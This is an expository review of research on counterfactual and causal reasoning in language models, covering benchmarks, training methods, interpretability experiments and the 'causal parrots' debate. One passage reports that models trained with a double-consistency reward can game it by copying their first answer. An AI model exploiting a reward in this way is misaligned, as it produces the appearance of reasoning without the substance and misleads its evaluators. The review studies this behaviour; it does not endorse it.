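Suppose the program received 20 and returned 23. What would it have returned for 10? Only r = 3 gives 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. In an easier version, the model is told that r is 3 and only has to run the program on 10. In many of the programs, several hidden values fit the observed result, and the model has to list every possible answer.

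Models did much better when they were given the hidden value. Vashishtha and colleagues report drops of 25 to 40% for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet when the models had to infer it. The gap also appeared in word problems about everyday purchases, where GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it was given the hidden amount and 68.6% when it was not.

Part of the gap exists because the calculation is hard. Working backwards from a result is often harder than working forwards, and with three hidden values there may be many combinations to check. An answer that misses one possibility gets no credit under the strictest scoring. But when models failed, they often took the wrong approach. Some abandoned abduction and assumed a convenient value for r because the problem looked too complex.

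Vashishtha and colleagues also count trying every possible value as a failure of planning, which seems too strict. Because r has only seven possible values, testing each one against the observed result is a sound way to do abduction. We did something similar when we ruled out one kind of patient.

### Learning from examples or from rewards

The same study compared two ways of teaching small Qwen models to solve these problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own solutions and received a reward only when the final answer was exactly right. Both groups trained on short programs with simple if–else conditions.

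The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right set of answers, with two commercial models for comparison:

| | Short if–else programs | Longer if–else programs | Three hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
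| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning helped most on programs like those in training. Its benefit shrank on programs with three hidden values and disappeared on while loops, which repeat a calculation until some condition fails. Reinforcement learning carried over better to these unfamiliar programs, but the trained model still got more than 90% of the while-loop problems wrong. Vashishtha and colleagues found that the model usually had the right plan for these problems but made arithmetic mistakes.

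Reinforcement learning on programs also improved the models' answers to word problems, while supervised fine-tuning made them worse. This is the more impressive transfer because the word problems contain no code, but some of them don't require abduction. In one, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each with a 14% discount, plus an unstated fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what 11 would have cost. The intended solution is to infer the 50-cent fee and then recalculate the bill. But the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so a model can multiply $353.88 by 11/6 and get the correct answer, $648.78, without inferring the fee.

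Pattern matching could explain why imitation transferred poorly, since a model can copy the form of a worked solution without learning when each step applies. The results after reinforcement learning are harder to explain, because a model that had learned only the surface features of short if–else programs should not have improved on word problems about catering.

#### Similar questions with opposite answers

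In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) tried to make surface similarity misleading by writing pairs of questions about the same events with opposite answers. For example, "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" has the answer no, while "Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams?" has the answer yes. They put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The questions are about what causes what, not what would have happened, so they test only part of what counterfactual reasoning requires.

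Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B either on answers alone or on answers preceded by a short causal explanation. On questions where one cause, such as the monsoon, has several effects, the model scored 52.9% before this training, 52.4% after training on answers alone and 89.2% after training with explanations. Explanations helped less on chains of causes, where the model scored 63.9% after training on answers alone and 69.0% after training with explanations.

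Answer-only training seems to have taught the model very little. Wang and colleagues conclude that it leaves a model dependent on similarities in meaning, but a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would have scored close to zero, not 52%, because the answers in each pair are opposite.

The benefit of explanations is also hard to interpret. A training explanation might state that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams and that the monsoon accounts for the link between them. The matching test question asks whether the monsoon causes both. The model may have answered correctly because the answer was almost stated in its training data, not because it had become better at reasoning about causes.

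Another experiment suggests that the model learned partly superficial habits from the explanations. Wang and colleagues inserted the same irrelevant passage before every explanation in the training data. This did not change the causal relations, but accuracy fell by an average of 16 points. It fell by only 9 points for a version trained with progressively less of each explanation, so that it had to rely less on the exact wording.

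#### Changing a fact and changing it back

All these methods need questions with known answers, which are expensive to produce in large numbers. *Better Think Thrice* proposes a check that doesn't, called *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, changes one of the facts and answers again, then changes the fact back and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. In symbols, the score is

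DCC = 1 if Ŷ(0) = Ŷ′(0), and 0 otherwise

where Ŷ(0) is the model's answer to the original question and Ŷ′(0) is its answer after the fact has been restored.

For Ravi's catering bill, the model would calculate the price of six trays, then of 11, then of six again. If it failed to restore the original number, or changed something else, the last answer would probably differ from the first. The check is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so the first answer doesn't have to be right.

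The check does not cover the middle answer, which is the actual counterfactual. A model could say that 11 trays cost a million dollars and still pass by returning to its original price for six. It could also copy its first answer, since it normally writes all three in one response. *Better Think Thrice* acknowledges that models can learn this trick when the check serves as a training reward, and recommends stopping training early. Having the model answer each question separately would make copying harder but would take more compute.

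The check was still useful for choosing between answers. The researchers had six small open models retry until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This generally improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added "if" condition. On programs with a changed piece of text, it helped the two Llama models but made the Phi and Qwen models worse. One likely reason, seen in examples of the models' work, is that they sometimes failed to undo their own change, so the third question differed from the original.

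## What happens inside a model during counterfactual reasoning?

A model that recalculates Ravi's catering bill and one that copies its first answer can give the same reply. Asking the model how it got its answer doesn't settle which it did. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes adding the digits and carrying the 1. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that one internal process approximates the answer while another works out the last digit, and the model combines the results. Claude probably learned its explanation from people's written explanations and developed its method separately through practice.

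Researchers can instead examine a model's internal activity. A model processes text through a series of *layers*, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word in the text. *Attention heads* are parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. *Neurons* are small units that transform the information at each word separately. The model uses the last word's final list to score every possible next word.

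A model's internal activity may contain information that has no effect on its answer, so researchers change one part of the activity, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes. This kind of experiment belongs to "doing", the middle level of Pearl's ladder.

### A stored fact against a contrary statement

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could complete the sentence with "Google", from the prompt, or "Apple", from stored knowledge. All 10,000 prompts contradicted facts that the model otherwise got right. GPT-2 small preferred the word from the prompt in 96% of cases, and the larger Pythia-6.9B did so in 70%.

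To find out which parts of the network decided the matter, Ortu and colleagues used the fact that each layer adds to the numbers it receives:

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the list of numbers after layer l, aˡ is what the attention heads add, and mˡ is what the neurons add. Converting each addition into word scores shows how much it raises the score of "Google" relative to "Apple".

In GPT-2's early layers, the information favouring "Apple" was at the word "iPhone", and the information favouring "Google" was at "Google" itself. The first five layers had little effect on which answer the model favoured. After that, attention heads moved both kinds of information to the end of the prompt, where the model came to favour "Google". The heads generally had more influence than the neurons.

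Two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads accounted for about 70% of the effect against "Google". They mostly attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than retrieving "Apple" from the word "iPhone". When Ortu and colleagues switched both heads off, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying the attention these heads gave to "Google" by five instead raised the share from 4.13% to 50%. In Pythia, changing three attention values raised the share from 30% to 50%.

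The two heads may have no special connection with facts. Callum McDougall and colleagues had already found that these heads suppress copying in GPT-2 generally. A head that lowers the score of any word the model is about to repeat would make "Apple" more likely here simply because "Apple" is the main alternative.

The task also requires much less than counterfactual reasoning. A model that always repeated the word after "developed by" would get every answer right without working out what would follow if Google had made the iPhone. It would fail Yamin and colleagues' question about where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada. Still, the models did more than copy, since they gave the stored fact more often when the true and contrary words were similar in meaning. Pythia did so in almost 45% of cases for the most similar pairs.

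These findings only partly hold in other models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia but found that the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialized. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring stored knowledge can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head's behaviour on the iPhone prompt may therefore reveal little about its role in a longer question.

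The choice between the prompt and stored knowledge may depend on something more general than individual heads. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) cites work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to choose between the two. They found a single direction in one layer's activity that controlled how much the model relied on each source. But a counterfactual question about the Eiffel Tower requires both sources, so making the model rely entirely on either one would not produce counterfactual reasoning.

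### Does the model register that a premise is false?

A person who supposes that Paris is in Italy still knows that it is in France. Researchers look for something similar in models using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from internal activity. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) applied probes to 1,000 questions that people had asked on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked directly whether the questions were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound ones an average score of 0.93 and the flawed ones 0.84.

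Probes were somewhat better than asking the model at separating questions with false assumptions from those without. They scored 0.69 to 0.73 across models, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 for asking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the models' internal activity contained some information about the false assumptions that didn't affect their answers. A probe only finds a correlation, though, so it can't show why. The signal it detects might come from unusual wording rather than falsehood.

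Probes also have trouble distinguishing a supposition from a belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that when a prompt states a false claim as fact, the model's internal activity for that claim comes to resemble its activity for known truths more than for known falsehoods. The model may have accepted the claim, but *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may instead detect whether a statement is coherent or likely in its context. "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" is coherent after a premise that puts Paris in Italy, even if the model still represents it as false in reality.

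A model's accuracy also depends on how the prompt presents a falsehood. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the Italian model Minerva-7B answered wrongly on 18 of 25 prompts that took a falsehood for granted, but on only 3 of 25 that used another framing, labelled "false premise". In most of the 18 failures, it evidently had the correct information but did not use it.

### From Dallas to Austin, and to Sacramento

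Given a premise, a model has to work out the consequences, often through steps it never writes down. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized "Austin" from similar sentences. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

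Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept such as Texas. They traced which features affected which others, and then tested the result by changing the activity of Claude itself:

1. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals.
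2. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals, while the Texas features stayed mostly the same.
3. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the features for California.
4. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento".

Claude had never received a prompt suggesting that Dallas was in California. If it had only memorized the link from Dallas to Austin, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of another state should not have made it name that state's capital. The experiment is strong evidence that Claude used an intermediate step, although Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

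"Sacramento" is also the right answer to the counterfactual question "If Dallas were in California, what would be the capital of its state?" But here the researchers made the counterfactual change themselves by altering the model's activity. In Pearl's terms, they carried out the action step, leaving Claude the prediction step. With an ordinary counterfactual question, the model has to make the change itself and decide how far it extends, and the models Yamin and colleagues tested had trouble with this.

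The method also gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. They describe these cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how often it does so.

#### How often does the swap work?

Anthropic's follow-up from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports similar swaps on 50 two-step questions. For each word, the researchers found a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word, now or later. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across all 50 questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that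 fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to have used the animal before it had worked out the number of legs. When the researchers swapped the patterns for the animals, the effect appeared about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than when they swapped the patterns for the answers directly. This makes it less likely that swapping the animals worked only because the pattern for "spider" already contains some of the pattern for "8".

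They also tested whether different calculations use the same representation. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, or in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently or because the method fails to find the right patterns for them.

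Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the strongest of these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. In another test, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Fluent continuation and deliberate inference therefore depend on partly different activity, which is another reason not to treat a fluent ending to a changed story as evidence of reasoning. However, none of these experiments involved a counterfactual story.

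*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that a model recalls facts connected with several steps and then extracts the answer from among them, rather than working through the steps in order. If so, Texas and Austin could become active together. The timing of the spider and ant swaps is evidence against this for Claude, at least on the questions where the swaps worked. In the 30% to 46% of trials where they failed, Claude may have used other methods, including shortcuts.

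### Inferring the background in a small network

The Dallas question doesn't require abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Moritz Miller, Bernhard Schölkopf and Siyuan Guo trained small networks on an artificial task that does. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers generated by

y = βx + u

where β is the same for every pair in the prompt and u is background noise that differs from pair to pair. The prompt then points to one pair and asks what its y would have been with a different x.

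Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3, y = 7. The noise must be 1, because 7 = 2 × 3 + 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A network that skipped abduction would predict 10. The prompt states neither β nor u, so the network has to estimate β from the other pairs and then recover the noise for the chosen one. Equivalently, it can copy the observed y and adjust it:

y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

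where x′ is the new value of x and y′ is the answer.

Miller and colleagues proved that a broad class of counterfactual problems reduces to copying and transforming observed values in this way. The proof requires that x and y together determine the noise exactly. It therefore doesn't cover the patient who took a drug and recovered, since she might have recovered without the drug or only because of it. Their task includes abduction, but only the easier kind, in which just one set of background conditions fits the evidence.

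A network with GPT-2's design learned the task almost perfectly when the prompt contained enough pairs. To find out which parts mattered, Miller and colleagues trained versions without neurons and a version without attention. The versions without neurons still improved as the prompt supplied more examples, but the version without attention did no better than guessing the average every time. The researchers conclude that counterfactual reasoning emerges in attention.

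That conclusion is too strong, because without attention the network can't pass information between positions. When it has to answer, it has access to the new x but not the earlier pairs, so it would fail any task that depended on them, even simple copying. Three older kinds of network, which carry information forward without attention, also learned the task, so attention seems to be one way to deliver the necessary information rather than a special source of counterfactual reasoning.

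Networks with eight attention heads in total also did better when the heads were spread over several layers than when they were all in one. This makes sense if later heads use the output of earlier ones, for example to adjust the right pair once earlier heads have located it.

The variety of the training data had a clear effect too. Each training sequence came from a setting θ, which governed its slope and noise. Miller and colleagues measured variety as

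effective number of settings = exp(−Σ p(θ) log p(θ))

where p(θ) is the probability of each setting. If 100 settings are equally common, the result is 100, and if one dominates, it is close to 1. More variety led to smaller errors, even when the test settings followed a different distribution from the training ones.

The networks also learned a harder version of the task, about predators and prey. Given one history of the two populations, they had to predict the whole alternative history that would have followed from different starting numbers and the same random disturbances. Miller and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that language models could generate counterfactual stories. But they trained the networks directly on correct counterfactual answers, and the data contained no language. The experiments show that such networks can learn abduction from suitable examples, but they don't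 show that a model trained on ordinary text has learned it.

### The soup on the stove and the soup on the table

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on short everyday scenarios in ordinary language, each with two possible answers. The questions are about cause and effect rather than what would have happened otherwise, but they test whether a reasoner can recognize that an event makes no difference.

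In one scenario, the soup is on the stove when Ali turns it on. People and models both correctly answered that the soup gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove. The expected answer is that the soup gets colder, but both often chose "warmer". They did much better when asked to infer the soup's location from its change in temperature. Told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, people readily inferred that the soup was on the table.

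Some of these errors may be reasonable guesses about the story. A reader may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup, since there is otherwise little reason to mention the stove. In a further test, 79% of people answered that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer for stew. Perhaps people are more likely to assume that someone is about to cook a stew.

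Such assumptions can't explain every error. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. People correctly answered only 58% of questions about compass directions and nearby objects, compared with 64% for distant places such as Milwaukee. Models also did worse on nearby objects. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same questions again, so inattention was not the main cause.

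People answered 71% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Gemma-4-12B, a much smaller model, scored only 61%, but its pattern of successes and failures was the most similar to people's, with a correlation of 0.89 across question types. The strongest models resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes.

#### Which heads made the models resemble people?

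Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of this resemblance inside the models. They studied attention heads, though they often call them "neurons". They made two kinds of small change to each scenario. One kind altered the structure and therefore the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". The other altered only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain.

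Researchers ran a model on a changed scenario, copied the activity of one attention head into the model's run on the original, and measured how much the relative probability of the two answers changed. They called a head content-sensitive if changing the scenario's content had the larger effect, and structure-sensitive if changing its structure did. The models had both kinds of head, so they represented some of the abstract relations in the scenarios.

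Activity in the content-sensitive heads better predicted which questions people would get right. Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off growing numbers of heads. Switching off content-sensitive heads in Gemma-4-12B quickly made its answers less like people's, while switching off structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The overall pattern held across 15 models. Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so these heads contributed to correct answers as well as to human-like mistakes.

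This is direct evidence that sensitivity to content helps produce the models' everyday causal judgements. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching. But part of the result follows from how they measured the models' resemblance to people. If people find questions about stew harder than questions about coffee with the same structure, only something sensitive to content could reproduce that difference. A head sensitive to structure could therefore be essential for getting the direction of causation right and still contribute little to the resemblance.

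The heads' location may also have mattered. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, and removing heads there affects all later layers. The random heads came from throughout the network, so they don't fully control for this. A better comparison would remove random heads from the same layers as the content-sensitive ones.

The experiments provide even less evidence about the best reasoners. Studdiford and Lupyan could not access the internal activity of GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-R1. The tests also differed, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning, while for Gemma they measured its immediate preference between two answers. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the strongest models do better because further training taught them to form abstractions suited to the task, not because their representations are more abstract in general. Switching off attention heads in Gemma cannot test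 that explanation.

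## Do these results show causal understanding or pattern matching?

Researchers who agree about how models behave still disagree about how to interpret it. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that language models succeed at causal questions only by repeating causal facts from their training text. Studdiford and Lupyan think models match patterns but that people do too. Pearl's ladder of causation once seemed to rule out models succeeding at causal questions, but he has partly changed his mind.

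### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues point out that a scientist can discover that air gets colder with altitude from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, while a language model can read it on Wikipedia. They call the first *understanding* and the second only *knowing*. A model that learns about causes by reading will also pick up false claims, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

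They use an example about chocolate to show how text can replace an experiment. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because wealth increases both. Suppose half of all countries are rich, and each rich country has an even chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, of having many laureates. Poor countries eat little chocolate and have few laureates. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, compared with a sixth of the others. But making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share with many laureates at a quarter. Someone with only the figures might predict a rise to a half, while someone who has also read that wealth explains both can give the right answer without an experiment.

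Zečević and colleagues conjecture that all of a model's causal successes work this way. In symbols,

f(Q) = A if and only if f(Q) minimizes training error

where Q is a causal question, A is the correct answer as it appears in the training text, and f(Q) is the model's answer. Proving this would take three steps: finding where the causal facts came from, showing that repeating them was the best strategy in training, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues concede that the first two steps are probably infeasible, so they tested only the third.

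One result in the paper that proposed the conjecture counts against it. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of causes with invented names such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Because the names were invented, GPT-4 could not have memorized what causes what, so it must have used the information in the prompt. It may have learned from text that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third, but applying that general rule to new words is more than reciting a fact.

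Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were more favourable in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), arguing that models are useful for causal work even though they fail unpredictably. Part of their evidence was high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of quantities where the task is to decide which affects the other. Algorithms for this task normally use measurements, but the models used only the quantities' names. Zečević and colleagues reply that a model can recall from text that altitude affects temperature. They add that the set's creators don't guarantee its answers, and that some pairs are obscure, such as the week of a measurement and the protein in a cow's milk.

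A medical researcher who needs a first sketch of what affects what can use an accurate list even if the model only recalled it. Zečević and colleagues therefore go too far when they call good results on this set "meaningless", and they accept that such results can be useful when they recommend models as a head start for causal research. Kıcıman and colleagues accept that repeating causal facts is a reasonable explanation of their results. The two groups mostly disagree about whether to call this ability causal.

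Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, extend the argument to "abduction", in the older and broader sense of inferring a likely cause from an effect. In their example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A model might suggest that he slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped the cup, and then judge slipping more plausible. They argue that the model is only reproducing a familiar kind of story. But they wrote the exchange themselves as an illustration, and a system that had really compared the two explanations could give the same answer.

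Skeptics also argue that a model has no bodily experience of causes, such as pushing a cup off a table. That may matter for some physical questions, but a historian with no experience of 1914 can still reason about what would have happened if the Archduke's driver had taken a different turning.

### Does the ladder of causation rule out understanding?

The causal hierarchy theorem seems to imply that a language model can't answer questions about actions or about what would have happened otherwise. Under the theorem, data from one level of the causal hierarchy almost never determine the answers to questions at the next level up. A language model learns by observing text, and observation is the lowest level, below actions and counterfactuals.

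This argument doesn't account for the causal information that text contains. A medical journal may report that a drug raised the recovery rate from 30% to 70% in a randomized trial, which is middle-level information. A coroner may write that a cyclist would have survived if she had worn a helmet, which is a top-level judgement. Zečević and colleagues call this a possible "loop hole" in the theorem, although they still list the theorem among their reasons for thinking that models are not causal. It is hardly a loophole, because the theorem allows for added assumptions about causes, and text contains many of them.

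Pearl now accepts this point. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie had placed machine learning on the bottom level. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl told Mackenzie (2023) that this had changed because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He had tested ChatGPT on an example from the book in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at their captain's signal, asking what would have happened if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first replied that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it explained that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl graded this answer A+.

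He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected it to need the same prompting again for a problem with the same structure but about inoculations, because it "won't generalize". This was too pessimistic about later models. Vashishtha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models on computer programs with hidden values, and the models also improved on word problems about everyday purchases. They did not improve on every kind of problem, but the improvement extended well beyond their training material.

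In *Turing Award Winner*, a 2026 podcast interview with Peterman, Pearl said that language models don't violate the rules of the ladder of causation, because they summarize "world models authored by you and me". He added that nobody knows how they do this. This leaves open the possibility that a summary good enough to answer new questions itself contains a causal model.

Wu and Yu conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that GPT-4 and similar models have refuted Pearl's original criticism of AI. They think that his structural causal models remain valuable, and that it still makes sense to give AI systems a separate engine for causal inference. They are right that the theorem does not make success impossible, but this doesn't show that models have learned abduction, action and prediction. A model could store the conclusions of a million trials and inquests and still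 fail on a new case. It could also have learned the three steps from textbooks that explain them, and we can't determine from the theorem which of these happened.

The theorem still applies when a model has only raw figures. Neither a model nor a doctor could distinguish our harmless drug from the double-edged one by their results, so this limit does not separate models from people.

#### Pearl's test with raw data

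Pearl told Peterman that the real test is to give a system raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, let it run experiments, and see whether it can work as a scientist. He thinks today's models could not do this without articles from the internet. He contrasts them with a baby in a crib, who learns by playing that the green toys make a noise and the yellow ones don't.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) compared adults and language models on a task using a "blicket detector", a device that responds only to some objects. They chose which objects to try and had to work out the rule, which required either any one of the right objects or several together. Some of the best models came close to people in identifying the rules, though they often explored less efficiently. Like people, they did worse when the rule required several objects together.

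This doesn't fully meet Pearl's condition, since the models had already learned from text, and psychologists have written about blicket detectors for years. But a model can't find out from an old article which objects will activate the detector in a new experiment. The condition is also stricter than the one we apply to human scientists, who read a great deal before their first experiment.

### What do mistakes show?

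Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone can do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. Studdiford and Lupyan illustrate the difference with even numbers. People who can correctly state how to recognize an even number sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one, and many who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. We don't conclude that these people lack the concept of an even number.

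Floridi and colleagues infer that models lack a check on their own reasoning from a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt asked for criticism. But the models could recognize the fallacies when asked to look for them, so their failure was in not looking without being asked. GPT-4o's difficulty with valid arguments for false conclusions was similar, since it almost disappeared when Joishy and colleagues first had the model say whether the conclusion was true.

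That kind of help is informative because it reveals neither the answer nor the method. Worked examples are less informative because, as Zečević and colleagues observe, once a prompt contains a worked solution, we can no longer tell whether the language model understands the task or is imitating the solution. Wu and colleagues' worked sums in base 9 have this problem to some extent.

We can also overuse the distinction between competence and performance. If we attribute every failure to performance, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. Anyone who claims that a model has a hidden competence should therefore find conditions in which it appears. Leading models might do better on CoBe if the prompt told them to keep earlier events fixed, but we can't credit them with that ability until a test shows it.

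### What do correct answers show?

Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and it answered that the metal is heavier. When they put this answer in the prompt, followed by "is what most people say, but in reality", GPT-3 wrote that the two weigh the same. The added words contain no information about weight, so GPT-3 must already have had the right answer available. But it may have produced that answer only because people often write "but in reality" before correcting a popular mistake. A correct answer can therefore come from an association between phrases, like the one between "vegetarians" and "cabbages".

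Some correct answers are even weaker evidence of causal understanding. When Zečević and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, the score of a model called Luminous on questions about chains of causes rose from 50% to 75%. But they found that such examples led Luminous to give the same answer to every question, and always answering "yes" would score exactly 75%.

Memorization is harder to detect. GPT-4 answered all the questions about chains of causes correctly, but an earlier version of *Causal Parrots* had been online before OpenAI trained the model. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned from their questions, though they can't prove it. The same doubt applies to Pearl's firing squad example, which appears in the first chapter of a popular book.

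Pearl argues that we can set this doubt aside when a system answers causal questions reliably, because that is so hard to fake. In his words, "faking it is having it". A system with no method would have to store a separate answer for every causal question, and the memory it needed would grow faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Three variables can form 25 causal graphs without loops, five can form 29,281, and ten can form more than four quintillion. A system that reliably answered questions about any of these graphs could not have memorized all the answers, so it would need a method for working them out.

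Pearl told Peterman that current models escape this argument by taking their answers from the internet. But they can do that only when someone has already written the answer down, and nobody has done so for newly generated problems. The high scores of o4-mini on Vashishtha and colleagues' if–else programs are therefore much better evidence of a method than any number of correct answers about altitude and temperature. They are still evidence only about programs, which state exactly what depends on what, whereas the reader of a story about a comet and a cloudy night has to work that out.

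### Do people's mistakes put them on a level with models?

Belief bias, the even numbers and the soup on the table all show that people's reasoning depends on content as well as structure. Studdiford and Lupyan found a similar case with a wagon. If Ali pushes on a wagon and it moves, people and models correctly infer whether he was in it or behind it. But when he pushes from inside the wagon, both usually mispredict whether it moves.

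Such results justify applying the same standard to people and models. If sensitivity to wording proved that a model had no causal understanding, it would prove the same about the people who answered the wagon question incorrectly. Changing a single word misled many of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants, although Floridi and colleagues expect people to adapt when a puzzle has a new twist.

Similar mistakes don't show that people and models reason in the same way. Models learn from people's writing and could pick up our common mistakes without sharing their causes. Studdiford and Lupyan recognize that behaviour alone can't show whether reasoning is abstract or depends on content. An abstract ability may appear only on some questions, and content-sensitive mechanisms could in principle produce perfectly consistent answers. They therefore examined the models' internal activity. They could not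 do the same with people, so their conclusion about human reasoning rests partly on an analogy with the models.

Shared mistakes don't imply equal ability either. GPT-5.2 did better than people on Studdiford and Lupyan's questions, but people were far better than GPT-2 at rewriting the TimeTravel stories. Anyone claiming that a model is as good as people at counterfactual reasoning has to specify the task, and should ideally give both the same time and instructions.

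### A version of the pattern-matching hypothesis that can fail

Floridi and colleagues attribute models' failures on reworded puzzles to pattern matching. They also attribute successes to it, even when a model outperforms people, because the model may have learned "patterns that humans might find unintuitive". They explain the improvement from one GPT model to the next as a better statistical approximation of language. They argue that a future model with a component for genuine abduction would only reinforce their view of the models without one. Each explanation might be true, but if we accept them all, no test result could count against the pattern-matching hypothesis.

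Studdiford and Lupyan's definition is broad in another way, because it counts "semantic knowledge at various levels of abstraction" as patterns. By that definition, Pearl's three steps are also a pattern, and a model that had learned to apply them to any story would still be matching patterns, as would a person who did the same. If every regularity that a system can learn counts as a pattern, the pattern-matching hypothesis is true of anything that learns, and we can't use it to predict whether GPT-6 Astra will make the same mistakes as GPT-2.

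Qin and colleagues' 2019 wording was better because they wrote about *frequent* patterns, and researchers can measure frequency. A version that can fail would predict that, for a given model and kind of question, answers depend on how often things go together in text and not on which of them causes the other. To test this, we need stories that vary the two separately:

| | The event causes the outcome | The event only accompanies the outcome |
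|---|---|---|
| **The words often go together** | Rain makes a street wet. | Rain makes a street wet and people open umbrellas. |
| **The words rarely go together** | A lever makes a bell ring. | A timer moves a lever and makes a bell ring. |

We then ask what would have happened without the rain, the umbrellas or the movement of the lever. In the left column, the street would have been dry and the bell silent. In the right column, the street would still have been wet and the bell would still have rung. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of answers in the top row, from left to right, in which the model removes the outcome along with the event, and let *c* and *d* be the same shares in the bottom row. Then

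effect of causes = (a + c)/2 − (b + d)/2

effect of association = (a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2

A model that followed only causes would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and a model that followed only associations would score the reverse. Most models would probably fall in between, and their two scores would show how much each influence matters.

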